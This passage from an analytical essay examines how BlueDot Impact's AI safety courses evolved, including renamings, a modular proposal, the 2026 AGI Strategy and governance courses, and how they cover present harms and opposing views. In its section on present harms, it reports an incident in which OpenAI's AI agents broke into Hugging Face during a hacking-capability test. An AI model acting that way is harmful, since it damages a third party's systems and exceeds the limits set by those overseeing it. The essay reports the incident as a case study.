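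The rewrite of session 2 is the only change whose stated reason closely matches an objection, and that objection came from BlueDot's own facilitators. BlueDot had already reworked the session once that year, after complaints about the workload. No published source shows BlueDot giving an objection from outside the field as its reason for a change.

BlueDot publishes an unusual amount about its decisions, including complaints it rejected and proposals it might never carry out. If it doesn't mention a criticism when explaining a change, that is somewhat stronger evidence that the criticism had no influence than it would be for an organisation that publishes nothing. It isn't proof, because designers can absorb a criticism from conversation and forget where they heard it.

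### The new organisation and the new name

BlueDot Impact's founders gave a practical reason for separating from EA Cambridge, the change that looks most like a response to critics of effective altruism. In their announcement, they said they created the organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses". This is easy to believe, since a local effective altruism group has other things to do. BlueDot Impact's advertisement for the next round also said that it had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism". BlueDot would not have written that if it were trying to hide the connection, although the advertisement was on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the connection would help recruitment.

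The change of name is harder to explain. BlueDot still called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals when it advertised the round that began in February 2023, but was using AI Safety Fundamentals by March 2024. One guess is that the organisers wanted a name that would suit a wider range of courses. Another is that they thought "AGI" sounded too speculative for the professionals they hoped to recruit.

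The new name made things slightly worse for critics who want the course to cover present harms, because it no longer signalled the course's limits. BlueDot Impact later dropped the name when it moved all its courses to one website. It gave easier navigation, less duplicated technical work and a clearer identity as reasons for the move, and did not mention the scope of the courses. BlueDot has since named its main course AGI Strategy, which again tells applicants which kind of AI the course is about.

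### The modular proposal

Jones published the modular proposal on 16 September 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts*. At the time, BlueDot's alignment and governance courses each had four weeks of introductions and general material on AI, then four weeks on its own subject, then five weeks of projects. People who took both courses repeated almost two-thirds of the content, and some complained.

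BlueDot Impact proposed moving the shared introduction into a separate course that anyone could start at any time, though it called this "a proposal, not a plan". The course would have five sessions, with automatic or peer marking and no facilitator. Projects would also become a separate programme. Jones gave many reasons for the change, including that people had to wait up to three months for a course to start, that long commitments put them off, and that longer courses gave participants more time to drop out. Jones also noted that only about half of those who reached the application form from LinkedIn advertisements went on to apply.

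None of these reasons concerns framing, but the draft syllabus would have partly addressed the AI ethics objection. After the session on risks, students were supposed to be able to "list several present harms and near-term risks of AI" and to have studied one case of harm in detail. Jones based this session on one in the governance course. Alignment students would have studied the same material if BlueDot had moved it into a shared introduction.

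The harms would still have led up to existential risk. Students would next have described how today's risks might grow as AI improves, and then explained how it could become an existential risk. Ethicists would probably find the coverage of harms too brief, and might object to the order. But students would at least have heard that AI already harms people, and had to learn the details of one example.

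BlueDot Impact carried out parts of the plan. It offered a five-day introduction to transformative AI, but unlike the open course Jones had described, it advertised only 20 places per course and asked people to apply. BlueDot now puts AGI Strategy first and keeps projects separate, which is close to the structure Jones proposed, but the learning objective on present harms does not appear in the headings of the AGI Strategy course.

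### Why BlueDot built the new courses

BlueDot Impact developed AGI Strategy and its new governance course after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024. The model's results surprised even experts, and BlueDot concluded that its existing courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming". Staff then interviewed more than 50 people from the AI safety community and read published work on strategy.

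They asked when AI would be capable enough to pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly dangerous abilities would spread to bad actors, whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The answers differed a lot. Some experts favoured central government control of AI training, while others preferred decentralised training and a more resilient society because they were more afraid of concentrated power.

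These interviews probably gave BlueDot a good picture of disagreements inside the field, but they were less likely to reveal a blind spot that the experts shared.

BlueDot organised the new courses around defence in depth, the principle of using several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. Nuclear reactors have backup cooling systems for the same reason. For AI, BlueDot proposed five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to AGI. These layers cover more than the 2023 alignment course did, and the last one includes economic reform.

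BlueDot expected fierce disagreement about how strict each layer should be, but added that "the debate shouldn't be whether we need these defensive layers". People who think governments should never restrict the training of AI models reject the first layer altogether, so a course designer who rules out their position has settled a contested question before the first session.

In spring 2026, AGI Strategy still had a unit called Defence in Depth, according to the contents in BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*. By autumn, BlueDot had replaced it with a unit on strategies for the transition to AGI, which includes a section called "Examining the objections" that was not in the spring contents. BlueDot has published no reason for adding the section, but people who want students to hear opposing views should welcome it.

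### Present harms in the 2026 units

BlueDot's new courses do the least to address the objection about present harms. In the spring version of AGI Strategy, students could choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Neither that version nor the autumn BlueDot Impact outline has a section on discrimination, working conditions or automated decisions that people can't challenge.

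Both 2026 courses include one harm that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Students discuss the response in the first unit of AGI Strategy and use the incident to practise reading evidence in the governance course. It is a good case study with a real victim, but it is not the kind of harm AI ethicists said the courses neglected.

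BlueDot Impact tells governance applicants what to expect. On the course page, it asks whether this is "corporate AI governance or AI ethics" and answers that the focus is frontier AI and AGI. It explicitly rules out corporate compliance, but not AI ethics. AI Safety Montréal, which organises the Montréal version, answers nearly the same question more directly, with "No."

That is clear enough for an applicant who wants to study biased hiring software, but it doesn't help students who haven't yet decided which harms matter most. BlueDot Impact promises on its AGI Strategy page that students will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter", and they will form it from a list that leaves out most of the harms ethicists study.

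### Opposing views

BlueDot Impact now assigns much better opposing readings than it did in 2023, when its governance course covered slowing down AI only in a brief overview. A two-hour group of readings, *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, includes a call from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies for tools to pace development, Anthropic's conditional promises, OpenAI's account of its own practice, and MIRI's draft treaty to prevent superintelligence.

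Students then read two objections to such restraints. One is a paper on the best time to build superintelligence by Bostrom, whose work many courses use to explain why AI is dangerous. In the other, Belrose argues that a pause would backfire. Students have to check whether the restraint they prefer would delay important benefits, obstruct safety work, concentrate power, or create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the pause ended. They must also write a page answering the strongest objection from Bostrom or Belrose.

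This exercise is demanding, and students can't complete it honestly by inventing a weak opponent. The treaty also partly addresses the criticism that the courses are too mild about catastrophe, because students read the case for stopping in the words of people who want to stop.

Another group of readings, BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?*, covers models that anyone can download and modify. Students read Kapoor and colleagues on marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. They also read Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on when release would become too dangerous. They then write the best argument against their own position and what would change their minds.

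Belrose and Kapoor are both well-known sceptics about the premises of AI risk. Belrose co-wrote a critique of counting arguments, and Kapoor co-wrote the case that AI is a normal technology. But BlueDot assigns their views on policy, with Belrose on pauses and Kapoor on open models, rather than their objections to the basic argument for catastrophe.

Each group also picks only one of the two debates, so many students will read just one. In August, BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* listed three more debates in preparation, on government control of AGI, the prospects for international governance, and the geopolitics of dangerous dual-use abilities. All five are about what to do rather than whether training tends to produce AI that seeks power.

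AGI Strategy has the same limitation. In the unit on objections, students now read critiques of Plan A, a proposal from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. Under Plan A, governments would let AI development continue as long as inspectors could verify it and it met safety conditions. One of the critics is Ngo, who wrote the original Cambridge curriculum. These critiques are unlikely to convince anyone that the danger is small, because they address a plan for surviving the arrival of AGI.

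In the unit on harms, students weigh the arguments and form their own view. AI Safety Montréal's list of core readings for the unit includes Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and Kevin Esvelt on bioweapons that threaten civilisation. Judging by their titles, none of the readings argues that these fears are exaggerated. BlueDot could fix this by assigning half an hour of reading from Gallow or Thorstad.

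### Named assumptions

The governance course is better at getting students to notice assumptions. In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, students compare Plan A with Plan S, a moratorium on developing more capable AI. BlueDot tells them to assume that international coordination is possible. It also warns them that the same team wrote both plans and recommends Plan A, so it includes MIRI's summary of its treaty to give them the case for shutting development down from an advocate.

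Students trace how each plan is supposed to lead to a good outcome, then look for its hardest requirement and the worst way it could fail. They may reject both plans, but must then "name a premise both plans share that you reject" and explain what follows. A student who doubts that AGI is close could say so here and get credit for careful reasoning. But students who choose Plan A or Plan S don't have to examine the shared premises, although they are the most likely to have accepted them without noticing. BlueDot could ask every student to look for a shared premise.

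The same unit includes *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which looks for assumptions that many governance proposals share, so that policymakers can act without closing off later choices. (This is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.) Students also have to make the best case for a view they disagree with. This is harder than voting against a one-sentence statement, as students did in 2024, and they have readings to draw on.

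In the last unit, BlueDot Impact asks students to name two or three uncertainties that would significantly change what they think needs doing. *Finding Your Leverage Point* then turns to careers and asks, for each task students consider important, whether anyone is already doing it well and whether it is a real gap or simply intractable. These questions resemble two of the tests 80,000 Hours uses to rank problems, but students use them to compare tasks within AI governance and don't have to compare AI with malaria or climate change.

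BlueDot comes closest to that comparison at the end, when it tells students to ask for the strongest argument that their plan is wrong, including that the work "isn't actually important". It suggests asking the discussion group, friends or Anthropic's AI model Claude. The group has just spent six units on the same readings, so a friend who works on something else would probably be the most useful person to ask.
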